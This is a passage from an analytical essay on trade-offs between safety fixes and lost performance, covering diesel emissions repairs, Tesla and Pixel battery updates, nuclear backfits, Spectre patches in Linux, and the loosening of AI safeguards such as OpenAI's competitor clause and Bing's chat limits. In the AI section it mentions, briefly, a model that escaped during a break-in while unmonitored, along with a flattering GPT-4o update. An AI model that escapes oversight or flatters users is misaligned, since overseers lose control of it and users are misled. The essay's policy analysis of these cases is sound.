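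The regulators had therefore accepted a lower safety standard, partly to protect performance. This was reasonable, because owners who hated the repair might have refused it and kept driving cars that polluted even more. The compromise was possible only because nitrogen oxides do their harm gradually and Volkswagen could pay to reduce them elsewhere. It would not work for help with a biological weapon, because nobody could offset that harm.

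For the newer vehicles, Volkswagen had to offer buybacks only if it missed a deadline for getting a repair approved. If every owner took part, buybacks would have raised its bill from about $1.2 billion to about $4.04 billion. The agencies approved the repair for the SUVs on October 20, 2017, three days before the first deadline, and the repair for the passenger cars on December 18, two days before theirs.

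The $500 payment could have had little influence on Volkswagen. Even if the company had owed it on all 80,000 cars, the total would have been $40 million, compared with the extra $2.84 billion it could owe if the repairs came too late. If a repair had needed a large cut in power to win approval in time, the obvious choice would have been to make the cut and pay the $500. The threat of further claims in court gave owners some protection, but Volkswagen had a much stronger financial reason to meet the emissions standard than to preserve performance.

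### How much performance the repairs cost

Mays (2018), in *We Test Whether You Should Buy a Post-Scandal Volkswagen TDI Diesel*, tested a 2013 Jetta SportWagen for the website Cars.com before and after its repair:

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy on a 136-mile loop | 44.2 mpg | 42.4 mpg | −4.1% |
| Peak horsepower | 135.4 | 133.1 | −1.7% |
| Peak torque (pound-feet) | 225.3 | 217.0 | −3.7% |
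| Time from 0 to 60 mph | 9.75 s | 9.67 s | 0.08 s faster |

The Jetta has a 2.0-litre engine, so the $500 clause in the 3.0-litre agreement didn't apply to it. If it had, the car would have been within all three limits. The fuel figures are rough because they come from one loop before the repair and one after, and the second was slower, averaging 34.5 mph instead of 40. The car's official combined rating fell by one mile per gallon. For the newest 2.0-litre cars, EPA and CARB confirmed in their own laboratories that the repair did not affect fuel economy.

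According to What Car?'s *Test shows worse MPG after Volkswagen emissions fix*, Volkswagen refused to compensate British owners because official laboratory tests had shown no loss of fuel economy. But Autocar reported that testers who drove a repaired Touran found its fuel economy had fallen by 6.1%, from 50.72 to 47.61 miles per imperial gallon. Its nitrogen oxide emissions had almost halved.

This car's result shows how much the choice of test matters when compensation depends on a measured loss, since Volkswagen could truthfully report no change on the official test. The US limit wouldn't have helped this owner either, because the drop is only about 2.6 miles per US gallon. A test of one car can't prove that most British owners lost fuel economy.

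### Tesla's battery update, 2019

The maker of a modern car can change its performance without a dealer visit. In May 2019, Tesla began sending Model S cars software that could limit the battery's maximum voltage, which reduces how much energy it stores. Two parked Teslas had caught fire in China earlier that year. Both had nearly full batteries, had recently used Tesla's fast chargers, and had a history of heavy use. The software applied the limit only to cars that had used fast charging often.

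Tom's Guide's *Tesla agrees to pay $1.5 million over battery throttling lawsuit* put the loss at about 12 to 30 miles of range and also reported slower fast charging. Owners received no regulator-approved notice beforehand, and Tesla did not offer to buy the cars back. Owners sued that August.

A lawyer also asked the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate whether Tesla had used the software to deal with a dangerous defect. NHTSA's *Battery Management Software Updates* (2021) reports that about 61,781 cars could have received the software, but the software had switched on the limit in only about 2,062 of them (3.3%). Of the 52 owners who complained to NHTSA about lost range, 22 had cars in which the limit was off, and their batteries may simply have aged. As with the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5, a restriction that affects a few people can make others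 suspect that it affects them too.

NHTSA refused to open an investigation. It can order a recall only if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, and it knew of no fires linked to fast charging in the United States, and none anywhere since May 2019, when Tesla began the updates. The updates may be part of the reason there were no fires after that date. If so, they helped Tesla avoid an investigation into whether the cars had needed them. The decision also did nothing about the lost range, because losing range is not a safety risk.

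Owners got compensation through the lawsuit instead. Green Car Reports described a reduction of 10% for about three months and 7% for another seven months, until Tesla restored full capacity in March 2020. In 2021 Tesla agreed to pay $1.5 million, including $625 to each of 1,743 owners. By then, according to settlement papers summarised on Tesla Motors Club, an owners' forum, 1,552 of the cars had regained their full voltage and 57 had new batteries.

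The lawyers told the court that $625 was "many times the prorated value" of the lost voltage, according to HotHardware's *Tesla To Pay Paltry $1.5 Million Settlement*. A rough calculation supports this. If a battery is worth $15,000 and lasts ten years, each month of use is worth $125. Losing 10% of that for three months and 7% for seven months comes to about $99, less than a sixth of $625.

But this calculation treats every mile of range as equally valuable. A driver with a short commute might not miss 30 miles, while one who now had to stop and charge on the way home might have paid far more than $99 to keep them. HotHardware also reported that Norwegian owners affected by the same update had won $16,000 each, about 26 times the US figure. The lost range alone can't easily explain that gap, which suggests there is little agreement on what such a loss is worth.

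### The Pixel 6a update, 2025

In July 2025 Google sent a compulsory update to Pixel 6a phones because some of their batteries could overheat, and it offered owners compensation from the start. On affected phones, the update reduces battery capacity and charging speed after 400 charge cycles. A phone that uses a full charge every day would reach that point in just over a year. Google didn't say how much capacity would fall.

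Owners of affected phones could choose a free battery replacement, $100 in cash or $150 towards another Pixel, although the options varied by country. The new battery was the best option because it removed the danger and restored the lost performance, so nobody had to estimate what the loss was worth. Google could offer it because the fault was in a replaceable part. A company that retrains an AI model has no equivalent part to replace, though it could sometimes offer affected users another model that does the lost task equally well.

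### The backfit rule for nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must normally justify a safety fix before it can require one at an existing nuclear plant, which gives plants a safeguard that car and phone owners lack. The NRC calls such a required change a "backfit". Under its backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, it has to show that the change would substantially increase public protection and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

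A cheap fix with a tiny benefit can fail the first requirement even if the benefit exceeds the cost. The rule gives no number for "substantial". The costs include the electricity lost while the plant is shut down for the work. The NRC also has to consider the radiation dose to workers and whether extra equipment would make the plant more complicated and therefore less safe.

The NRC doesn't have to meet these requirements in three situations: when a plant is breaking its licence or existing rules, when a fix is needed for "adequate protection" of the public, and when the NRC is deciding what adequate protection means. Cost can then affect how the plant makes the change, but not whether it must make it. This part of the rule came out of a 1987 case in which a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version because it could have let the NRC weigh costs when deciding how much protection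 was adequate. The NRC rewrote the rule the following year.

Adequate protection is therefore a minimum level of safety, and the NRC compares costs and benefits only for fixes that go beyond it. Because this minimum has no general numerical definition, the NRC has to judge whether a particular fix is needed to meet it, and that judgment determines whether the NRC weighs the fix's costs against its benefits.

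### The decision on filtered vents

The NRC had to make that judgment after the 2011 Fukushima accident. In the United States, 31 reactors had the same type of containment as Fukushima's or a similar one. The containment is the structure that keeps radioactive material in. If pressure builds up in an accident, operators can open a vent to stop the containment from bursting, but the vent may release radioactive material. A filter would catch much of it.

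In March 2012 the NRC ordered these plants to have reliable vents, as a matter of adequate protection. It did not put filters in that category, so they had to pass the cost test. That November its staff recommended filters, at about $15 million per reactor. A stronger vent without a filter, built to work even after the fuel had begun to melt, would cost about $2 million. The staff acknowledged that the benefits they could measure did not cover the cost of the filters. They based their recommendation on benefits they could not easily put in dollars, above all the value of another barrier if everything else failed.

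A simplified calculation shows why the filters were hard to justify on cost. Suppose a reactor has a one in 50,000 chance of a severe accident each year and will run for another 25 years. Its chance of an accident over that period is about one in 2,000, so a $15 million filter pays for itself only if it would prevent at least $30 billion of harm in an accident. Fukushima's total cost was well above that, but a filter would have prevented only part of it. If the true chance of an accident is ten times higher, the filter has to prevent only $3 billion of harm, which is much more plausible.

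In March 2013 the commissioners ordered the stronger vents and asked for more work on filters. They dropped the idea of requiring filters in 2015, after further analysis estimated that the risk to people living nearby was well below the NRC's safety goals even without filters.

Plant owners avoided a large expense, and the public got a smaller improvement than the staff had wanted. Whether that was right depends mainly on how much one trusts estimates of very rare accidents. When the evidence is uncertain, the backfit rule favors leaving an existing plant as it is, which is sound only if the plant is already safe enough.

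### Approval, compensation or a burden of proof

The table compares who chose the terms in each case and who paid.

| Case | Who set the terms | Unit | Who paid for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen 3.0-litre repairs | Volkswagen and its customers, with a court's approval | Miles per gallon, horsepower and torque | Owners up to the limit, Volkswagen $500 beyond it |
| Tesla update | Tesla, then a court settlement | Battery voltage and months | Owners at first, then Tesla |
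| Pixel 6a update | Google | Charge cycles before the limit starts | Google, for owners who took a battery or money |
| Nuclear backfits | The NRC, under its own rule | Dollars compared with added safety | The plant's owner |

Requiring approval in advance, as the FDA also does for changes to medical AI, did the most to let owners choose. Volkswagen had to disclose the losses before anyone accepted a repair, and the agencies could check some of the company's claims. But an owner who can refuse a fix may leave other people in danger. Mercedes had to improve its offer years after its settlement. OpenClassActions' *Mercedes-Benz AEM Incentive Program* describes a $2,000 payment for owners who had the repair by the end of August 2026.

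The diesel owners could refuse a repair that mainly protected strangers, but Pixel owners could not refuse one that mainly protected themselves and their households. The reverse would make more sense if the aim were to protect third parties while letting people decide about their own risks. The difference probably has more to do with technology, since Google can update a phone remotely and Mercedes needs the car in a workshop. AI companies can change a model for everyone at once, so they can protect third parties quickly, but their users depend on somebody else to object if a change reduces performance too much.

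Compensation lets a fix go ahead without delay and makes the company pay for at least some of the lost performance. It works best when the loss is easy to measure and similar for everyone. In the worked example, where a fix lowers an AI model's score from 80.0% to 79.2%, a proportional refund on a $20 monthly subscription would be 20 cents. That is far too little for a programmer whose main task has stopped working, though more than enough for most other users. A better remedy would be closer to Google's battery offer. For example, the company could give users access to an older model for the affected tasks where that is safe, or let them cancel a long contract.

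Compensation can also discourage a company from making a fix. If Tesla had expected to pay $16,000 to the owner of each of the 1,743 affected cars, almost $28 million in total, it might have waited for more fires before limiting the batteries. Compensation therefore has to be combined with a penalty for leaving the danger in place, as it was for Volkswagen. The company should also owe compensation for lost performance whether or not anyone can show that the fix was a mistake.

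A rule like the NRC's would put the burden of proof on whoever wanted the fix. In the worked example, a regulator would have to show that a successful attack was at least 2,700 times as bad as a failed task. For most everyday harms, that requirement would help prevent fixes that sacrifice more in performance than they gain in safety. For help with a weapon that could kill thousands, nobody has the accident record needed to prove the figure, so the regulator could not require the fix unless it could treat it as a matter of adequate protection.

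## Processors and operating systems: speed lost to security patches

No regulator approves each computer security fix, so the engineers who write the software mostly decide how much speed to give up. The developers of Linux, the operating system on many of the world's servers, make these decisions on public mailing lists. In November 2018 they reversed a fix that had more than halved the speed of some programs. The fix was one of many for Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of processor flaws researchers had disclosed that January.

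### Why the fixes slow computers down

To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results. But the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data that the processor can read faster than main memory. An attacker can measure how long different pieces of data take to read, work out which ones are in the cache, and use that to piece together secrets such as passwords.

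Meltdown let an ordinary program read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. That memory used to share an address space with every program, and the fix moved it out. Reis (2019) explained in a university lecture that switching between a program and the kernel takes more work after this change. The slowdown depends on how often the program calls the kernel. If each call took an extra fifth of a microsecond, 1,000 calls a second would waste 0.02% of the program's time, and a million would waste 20%.

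Spectre attacks exploit the branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses where a program will jump next. The attacker's code repeats a pattern until the predictor guesses wrongly for another program and sends it down a path that exposes its data. Some fixes clear the predictor or limit its use, so programs that depend heavily on correct guesses slow down the most.

### The STIBP reversal

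Many processor cores run two streams of instructions at once, and both streams use the same branch predictor. A hostile program can therefore mistrain the predictor while its victim runs on the same core. Intel's *Single Thread Indirect Branch Predictors* (2018) describes a setting, STIBP, that restricts this sharing. An engineer at the software company SUSE wrote a patch that turned STIBP on for every program, and the Linux maintainers accepted it for the next version, 4.20. According to *Taming STIBP* (Corbet, 2018), they also added it to four older versions already in use.

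On November 18, Linus Torvalds (2018), who created Linux and still has the final say over its code, objected in *STIBP by default.. Revert?* that nobody had mentioned how much the patch would slow things down, and that some workloads had lost 50% of their speed. He argued that the patch gave nothing to people who worried about such attacks, because they had already stopped their processors from running two streams per core. He wanted a default that "doesn't kill performance", with a warning for everyone else.

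The patch's author, Jiri Kosina (2018), replied that the benchmarks run before the complaint had been noisy and inconclusive, and that a press report had put the loss at 3% to 20%. Kosina also thought the danger was practical, since code in one browser tab might steal data from another. Kosina had seen this demonstrated, though not between two streams on one core. Simply removing the patch would leave people with only one protection, running one stream per core, which could be slower still.

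Arjan van de Ven (2018) of Intel then wrote that AMD's documentation advised against turning STIBP on by default and that Intel agreed. He called such settings "expensive big hammers", the only kind of tool Intel could add by updating the built-in software of chips it had already sold. Kosina, the patch's author, replied that the Intel guide he was using, from May, contained no such advice, and van de Ven promised that a correction was coming.

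Phoronix, a website that tests Linux, had meanwhile traced the slowdown to STIBP by working through the changes in the new version, as it described in Phoronix's *The Spectre/Meltdown Performance Impact On Linux 4.20*. It then ran 43 tests on a 16-core Intel processor and published the results as *STIBP 4.20 WIP Tests*. These are some of them:

| Test | Linux 4.19, no STIBP | Linux 4.20, STIBP for every program | Linux 4.20, narrowed STIBP |
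|---|---|---|---|
| Optcarrot, a game-console emulator (frames per second) | 135.8 | 59.2 | 137.2 |
| Redis database, GET requests (millions per second) | 2.90 | 1.87 | 2.68 |
| PHPBench, a web-programming test (score) | 702,953 | 494,315 | 700,618 |
| PostgreSQL database (transactions per second) | 483,719 | 425,780 | 487,170 |
| Memcached, storing data (operations per second) | 69,573 | 67,250 | 69,676 |
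| Blender, rendering a picture of a car (seconds, lower is better) | 123 | 132 | 123 |

With STIBP on for every program, all 43 tests ran slower. The median speed loss was about 12%, but nine tests lost less than 5% and five lost more than half. Three of those five timed only tiny library functions, and few users would notice a slowdown in those functions alone. Torvalds and Kosina had each accurately described part of this range.

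Torvalds decided within hours that the code could stay, but that Linux had to stop turning STIBP on for everybody, because it was "clearly way more expensive than people were told". The maintainers removed the patch from three of the four older versions. The fourth, Linux 4.18, had stopped receiving updates, so anyone who stayed on its last release kept the slowdown.

For Linux 4.20, Thomas Gleixner and other developers limited STIBP to programs that ask for it and programs that use seccomp, a Linux feature for restricting what a program may do (Gleixner 2018, *x86/speculation*). They had made the change by December 1, 13 days after the first objection, and owners could still turn STIBP on for all programs. The change restored nearly all the lost speed, though one Redis test stayed about a third slower than under Linux 4.19, perhaps for another reason. Gleixner had also found that the existing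 code failed to protect tasks within the same program from one another, and the developers corrected this, so the faster version was also safer in that respect.

Phoronix's article on the narrowed version lists Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSH and Docker among the programs that use seccomp or can use it. The new default therefore covered much of the software that handles untrusted code or connections. Other programs stayed exposed to an attacker who could run code alongside them on the same core, unless their developers knew to request protection.

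It is hard to say how serious that was. A year after the disclosure, the developers of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, knew of no Spectre attacks outside research and private experiments, according to their *A year with Spectre*. But an attack that only reads data may leave little evidence.

Ingo Molnar (2018), another maintainer, announced that any future patch turning on a protection of this kind would have to include performance measurements. Developers must measure the loss, but nobody has said how much is too much. A fixed limit would have been awkward because the same setting can slow one processor much less than another. Phoronix's *AMD Adding STIBP "Always-On Preferred Mode" To Linux* reported that AMD preferred to leave STIBP on all the time for some of its chips. Cooper (2022) followed AMD's recommendation for Zen 3 processors in Xen, a program that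 runs virtual machines. A protection that was too slow in 2018 may be worth reconsidering on newer hardware.

### Faulty fixes and slow ones

On January 22, 2018, Intel told computer makers, cloud providers and users to stop installing its first Spectre patches because they made computers reboot unexpectedly. Fortune's *Intel Says the Patch Designed to Fix Flawed Chips Is Faulty* (2018) noted that customers had also been complaining for weeks about lost speed, a separate problem. Intel maintained that typical home and office users shouldn't see significant slowdowns.

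SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft had confirmed the patches could also cause data loss or corruption. Microsoft's *Update to disable mitigation against Spectre, Variant 2* switched off only the part of the protection that depended on Intel's patch. As of January 25, Microsoft knew of no attacks using Variant 2, which made the rollback easier to justify. It advised customers to turn the protection back on once Intel fixed the problem, and later issued an update that turned it back on.

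No limit on lost performance would have helped Intel here. A fix that corrupts data has to be withdrawn unless the danger it prevents is worse, and it can return for the same purpose once the fault is corrected. A fix that works but slows the system too much needs a faster design, a narrower scope or an owner willing to accept the loss.

V8's developers found a cheaper design on their second attempt. A web page can contain hostile code, so they first inserted instructions that stopped the processor from guessing at critical points. That made V8 two to three times slower on Octane, a JavaScript test. Next they let the processor guess but made wrong guesses useless to an attacker:

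$$\text{value returned} = a[i] \times \text{poison}$$

Here a[i] is the data the program reads, and "poison" is a number that is normally 1 but becomes 0 when the processor has guessed wrong. Ordinary results stay the same, but an attacker who provokes a wrong guess gets only zeros. This version slowed the Octane benchmark by less than 20%.

Even so, the team concluded that it couldn't block every leak this way. The protections were complicated and hard to test, and at least once a later compiler change had silently undone them. For one variant of Spectre, the developers found no workable software fix. Chrome instead adopted site isolation, which puts different websites in separate processes so that hostile code has no valuable data in its own process to steal. Google (2018) considered this kind of separation the most effective protection.

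According to V8's *Untrusted code mitigations*, the engine now leaves its own protections off by default on platforms where the browser is expected to isolate sites. The protections had little effect on a typical web-application test but could slow heavy calculations by up to 15%. The slowdown was therefore only part of the reason for dropping them, and probably the smaller part.

Site isolation increases Chrome's memory use by 10% to 13%, according to OSNews' *Ambitious browser mitigation for Spectre attacks comes to Chrome*. A regression threshold based only on speed would not have caught this increase, though someone with an old laptop and many open tabs might notice it. The protection is also incomplete, since Agarwal, O'Connell and colleagues, in *Spook.js*, later demonstrated an attack on Chrome's strict form of site isolation.

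### Limits of 5% and 10%

*SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013) surveyed defences against memory errors, the programming faults that let attackers read or overwrite data they shouldn't reach. Researchers had invented much stronger defences than the ones in use, but software makers ignored them, in large part because they slowed programs down. The summary on Papers We Love gives the most slowdown people would tolerate in practice as roughly 10%. This figure was an observation about what people had adopted, not a rule they had to follow.

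Microsoft set a stricter figure in the criteria for its BlueHat Prize, a contest for new defences that opened in August 2011. Defences had to be practical; for example, their overhead should be no more than 5% in processor time and memory. They also had to remain compatible with existing programs and not make them harder to use. Practicality counted for 30% of the marks, difficulty of bypassing the defence for 30%, and impact for 40% (Moussouris, 2011). A panel of Microsoft's own security engineers judged the 20 entries, according to Microsoft (2012). For a later reward programme, Microsoft (2015) listed performance as one of five criteria.

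Neither percentage means much without a list of programs to test. STIBP slowed nine of Phoronix's 43 tests by less than 5% and 18 of them by less than 10%, so a developer could have claimed to meet either limit by choosing which programs to test. *Benchmarking Crimes* (2018) points out that researchers could already build very secure systems if speed didn't matter, but practical defences give up some security to run fast enough. A misleading speed test can therefore hide a poor trade-off between security and speed.

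The 10% figure still seems a fair guide to defences that software makers are free to ignore. Rebert (2026), in *Memory Safety at Scale*, treats protection against reading or writing outside a block of memory as having acceptable overhead. Protection against using memory after a program has released it remains a gap. For Fil-C, a system that makes C programs memory-safe, Rebert quotes estimates of one to four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory. Even the lowest memory estimate is a 200% increase, 40 times the figure suggested for the BlueHat Prize.

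Emergency patches have caused slowdowns well above both figures. In November 2018, Phoronix found that one group of Java tests ran 5% to 33% faster with the Spectre and Meltdown fixes switched off. At the time, those fixes still included STIBP for every program. Many owners tolerated such losses because the fixes were on by default and addressed a known flaw. An emergency patch stays in place unless somebody removes it, whereas somebody has to choose to adopt a new defence. I suspect this difference explains the owners' tolerance better than any calculation of risk does.

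### The 2025 graphics decision

In 2025, Intel and Canonical, the company that develops Ubuntu Linux, agreed to remove a Spectre protection from Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs use a graphics processor for general calculations. They removed it because it slowed those calculations too much; without it, they could run up to 20% faster. In *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, the security expert Schneier (2025) agrees with the companies' explanation that the kernel already protected against Spectre, so the extra layer no longer had "enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff".

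Ubuntu's change would leave the kernel's protections in place, according to Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance*. It would speed up only programs that use the OpenCL or Level Zero interfaces, so games would probably run no faster. Intel's own downloads of the software already left the protection out, according to Wccftech's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel GPU Security Mitigations To Improve Graphics Performance*, so people who got the software directly from Intel weren't giving up the speed that Ubuntu users were.

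A 20% loss is twice the 2013 limit, but the companies justified their decision on the grounds that the layer now added little protection. A large loss may be acceptable when a fix is the only barrier, but excessive once another barrier does the same job. Old fixes are therefore worth rechecking, though few organisations have an incentive to do so unless customers complain.

The argument for removing the GPU mitigations depends on the kernel having its own Spectre fixes. Some Ubuntu users run their own kernels without those fixes, and the GPU mitigations may have been their only protection against Spectre. *Ubuntu disables Intel GPU security mitigations, promises 20% performance boost* reported that Canonical advised these users to keep the mitigations, but they would have to build the software themselves. The software also displays a warning on such kernels. The companies' statement gives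 no estimate of the risk that remains for everyone else.

### Letting operators choose

Linux now lets the people who run a computer choose protections according to the attacks they expect. The old controls required them to understand each processor flaw separately. AMD's *X86 Attack Vector Controls* (2024) counted about 15 such flaws and observed that few people understood them or knew when to worry. Torvalds merged the second part of the new controls in July 2025, for Linux 6.17, according to the *History log of /linux/Documentation/admin-guide/hw-vuln/attack_vector_controls.rst*. They group the fixes by who might attack whom:

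| Attack | When AMD suggested the protection is unnecessary |
|---|---|
| A program attacks the kernel | The computer runs no untrusted programs |
| One program attacks another | The computer runs no untrusted programs |
| A virtual machine attacks its host | The host runs no untrusted virtual machines |
| One virtual machine attacks another | The host runs no untrusted virtual machines, or only one machine |
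| Code attacks its neighbour on the same core | No untrusted code can run there |

Linux turns on all its protections against processor flaws by default, except for some of the protection between threads sharing a core, according to the kernel documentation's *Attack Vector Controls*. AlmaLinux's copy of the guide encourages administrators to regain speed by switching off protections that are irrelevant to their systems. When someone discovers a new flaw, the developers add its fix to the relevant group of protections, so an administrator's earlier choice applies to it automatically.

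This solves the problem that a single regression threshold doesn't suit every user. A research institute that runs only its own simulations on a locked-down cluster gains almost nothing from protecting programs from one another, and may lose a tenth of its computing power by doing so. A cloud provider that rents the same hardware to strangers badly needs that protection.

But operators can misjudge what they are running. A laptop with a web browser runs code from every site its owner visits, which was the danger Kosina raised in 2018. Yet many people would count their own laptop among the single-user systems that AMD gave as an example of computers without untrusted programs. Choices can also go out of date. Kaplan (2025), in *Documentation/x86*, expects the risk of attacks on the kernel to change as developers improve its defences, but thinks the risk of one program attacking another probably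 won't. The controls treat the two risks separately for this reason, and operators should review their choice about kernel attacks more often.

People who depend on somebody else's setting are the most exposed. A hosting company that switches off protection between virtual machines can sell more computing power from the same hardware, while its customers bear the risk of stolen data and may never learn of the decision. I think the company should have to tell them. The same conflict limits how far AI companies can copy the idea, since the victim of an AI-assisted attack is rarely the user who asked for help. This is one reason Anthropic loosens its filters only for users it has vetted.

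In 2023, NVD's *CVE-2023-1998*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, recorded that Linux had sometimes left programs exposed even after they requested the Spectre protection. This happened on virtual machines at one or more major cloud providers because the kernel wrongly treated STIBP as unnecessary. Developers who had followed the instructions had no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

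Some projects prefer not to offer a choice. When Linux developers proposed limiting a related protection to programs that ask for it, the makers of Whonix, a privacy-focused operating system, kept it on for all programs. In the forum thread *spectre / meltdown mitigation defaults changed*, they accepted the loss of speed as manageable. Most of their users would probably agree, since they chose Whonix for its security.

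## Pressure to loosen thresholds, and AI safeguards that were relaxed

Within two weeks of the first complaint, Linux developers narrowed the scope of a security patch that slowed systems down. AI companies also hear about lost performance almost immediately, and they have several reasons to loosen the safeguard that caused it.

### Why companies loosen safeguards

The most obvious reason to loosen a safety threshold is money. If a filter makes 1% of ten million subscribers cancel a $20 monthly plan, the company loses $24 million a year, while the harm the filter prevents would mostly have fallen on other people. User approval can also outweigh safety concerns before a launch, as it did when OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

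A company loses more by restricting its model when it has rivals, because users who dislike the restriction can switch to a model without it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed common safety thresholds for all developers. According to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they argued that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, and that OpenAI had lost ground this way when it paused training that summer. OpenAI has an interest in describing its pause as a sacrifice, but the general point is hard to dispute.

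Safeguards also use computing power that a company could use for customers or research. The 20% overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring applies only to the work being monitored and varies a lot between tasks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An extra 20% is a sixth of the combined total, somewhat less than the "fifth of the machine" Constantin described. The cost is still large, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not plan to pass it directly to customers. Any saving from weaker monitoring would therefore go to OpenAI.

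A company can also save money by monitoring fewer models. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, attributed this to a failure to foresee what the model could do, so cost may not have been a factor.

I think the strongest pressure to loosen thresholds comes from false positives being easier for a company to see than prevented attacks. The company can count false positives every day, and annoyed users send it examples, but nobody sends it examples of attacks that a filter prevented.

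Suppose a safeguard prevents one serious incident every two years on average. If incidents happen independently at a rate λ per year, the chance of seeing none in t years without the safeguard is

$$P(\text{no incident}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

With λ = 0.5 incidents per year and t = 0.25 years, there is an 88% chance that the first three months will pass without an incident. Complaints will have dropped in the first week, so the decision to remove the safeguard will look like a success. The company would have to wait about six years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one incident. For harms this rare, a few months without an incident are almost no evidence that removing the safeguard was safe.

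### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI has written the pressure from rivals into its safety rules. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework has had a section on what happens when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities, the framework's two dangerous-capability thresholds, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, and it must also meet these conditions:

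- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues in the framework that a rival's release can raise the level of danger in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This follows from the formula in "Choosing the threshold". If nine in ten of the attackers whom OpenAI blocks would get the same answer elsewhere, blocking them prevents only a tenth of the harm. If one dangerous answer does as much harm as 10,000 needless refusals, the cut-off for blocking would then rise from about 0.01% to 0.10%.

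*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quoted a harsher view from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks. He thought that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause to mean that none of the company's safety promises were firm and that competition governed its decisions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, was glad that companies published their methods but worried that they would give a risk lower priority just as their models came close to posing it.

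OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced the change and defended it by citing the conditions. In the framework itself, OpenAI explains that it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. This is a fair answer to the charge that OpenAI could simply copy the least careful company. Goldman and Kahn's article also described the change as a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower, because it covers the level of safeguards and doesn't remove the need for them.

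The conditions still leave OpenAI a lot of room, because it decides for itself whether the overall risk has increased, and its safeguards need only be slightly more protective than a rival's. The online forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained more generally that the document was vague about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

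There is also a problem that no single company can solve by applying the clause honestly. Suppose six companies sell equally capable models, and five of them block a dangerous kind of request. Each of the five can correctly reason that loosening its own filter adds little danger, because attackers already use the sixth model. But once all five have loosened their filters, a government can't stop the attackers by shutting down the sixth model, because they can switch to one of the others.

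Under a part of the framework that has attracted less attention, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, meaning the models that rivals have released and what is known about their safeguards. This can make weaker safeguards look sufficient for the same reason as the clause, but the framework attaches none of the clause's conditions to it. A rival's carelessness could therefore lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without announcing that it had used the clause.

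OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement on September 1, when it named Astra as the company's first model with Critical hacking ability. The shared thresholds that Altman and Brockman proposed in November would deal with rivals better, by holding every company to one standard instead of letting each adjust to the lowest. But Altman and Brockman had not yet specified the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

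### The Bing limits, 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine with no limit on conversation length. Within days, it was giving hostile answers. Prakash (2023) described an exchange in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after a user turned out to be a journalist. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, attributed the problem to conversations of 15 or more questions, in which the model could become repetitive or pick up the user's tone.

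On February 17, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new conversation, and the model lost everything said so far. This made the model unusable for any task that needed a long conversation, but barely affected quick searches.

To show that the loss was small, Microsoft told users in a second *The new Bing & Edge* post that the vast majority found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The 1% figure is a poor measure of the effect of a five-turn cap, because conversations of ten or 20 turns would also hit it. Users needed to know the share of conversations that went past five turns, which Microsoft did not publish.

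Users objected on social media, and Microsoft began to raise the caps within the week. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* quotes Microsoft's promise to restore longer chats "responsibly". The table shows what followed.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Reason Microsoft gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | Long conversations confused the model |
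| About February 21 | 6 | 60 | User feedback |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Part of a larger software update |
| March 4 | 8 | 100 | None |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Progress on "quality of experience" |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 | None |
| By March 31 | 20 | 200 | A test of the higher limit |
| June 1 | 30 | 300 | None |

Both caps rose sixfold in 104 days. Executives announced most of the increases in short posts on Twitter. One post, reproduced in Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), announced the new daily limit and added "Enjoy!" Users noticed the March 4 increase before an executive confirmed it (Neowin, *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*, 2023). The closest thing to a safety argument came on March 8, when Yusuf Mehdi, a senior marketing executive, wrote that engineers' steady progress gave the company confidence (Digital Trends,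 2023).

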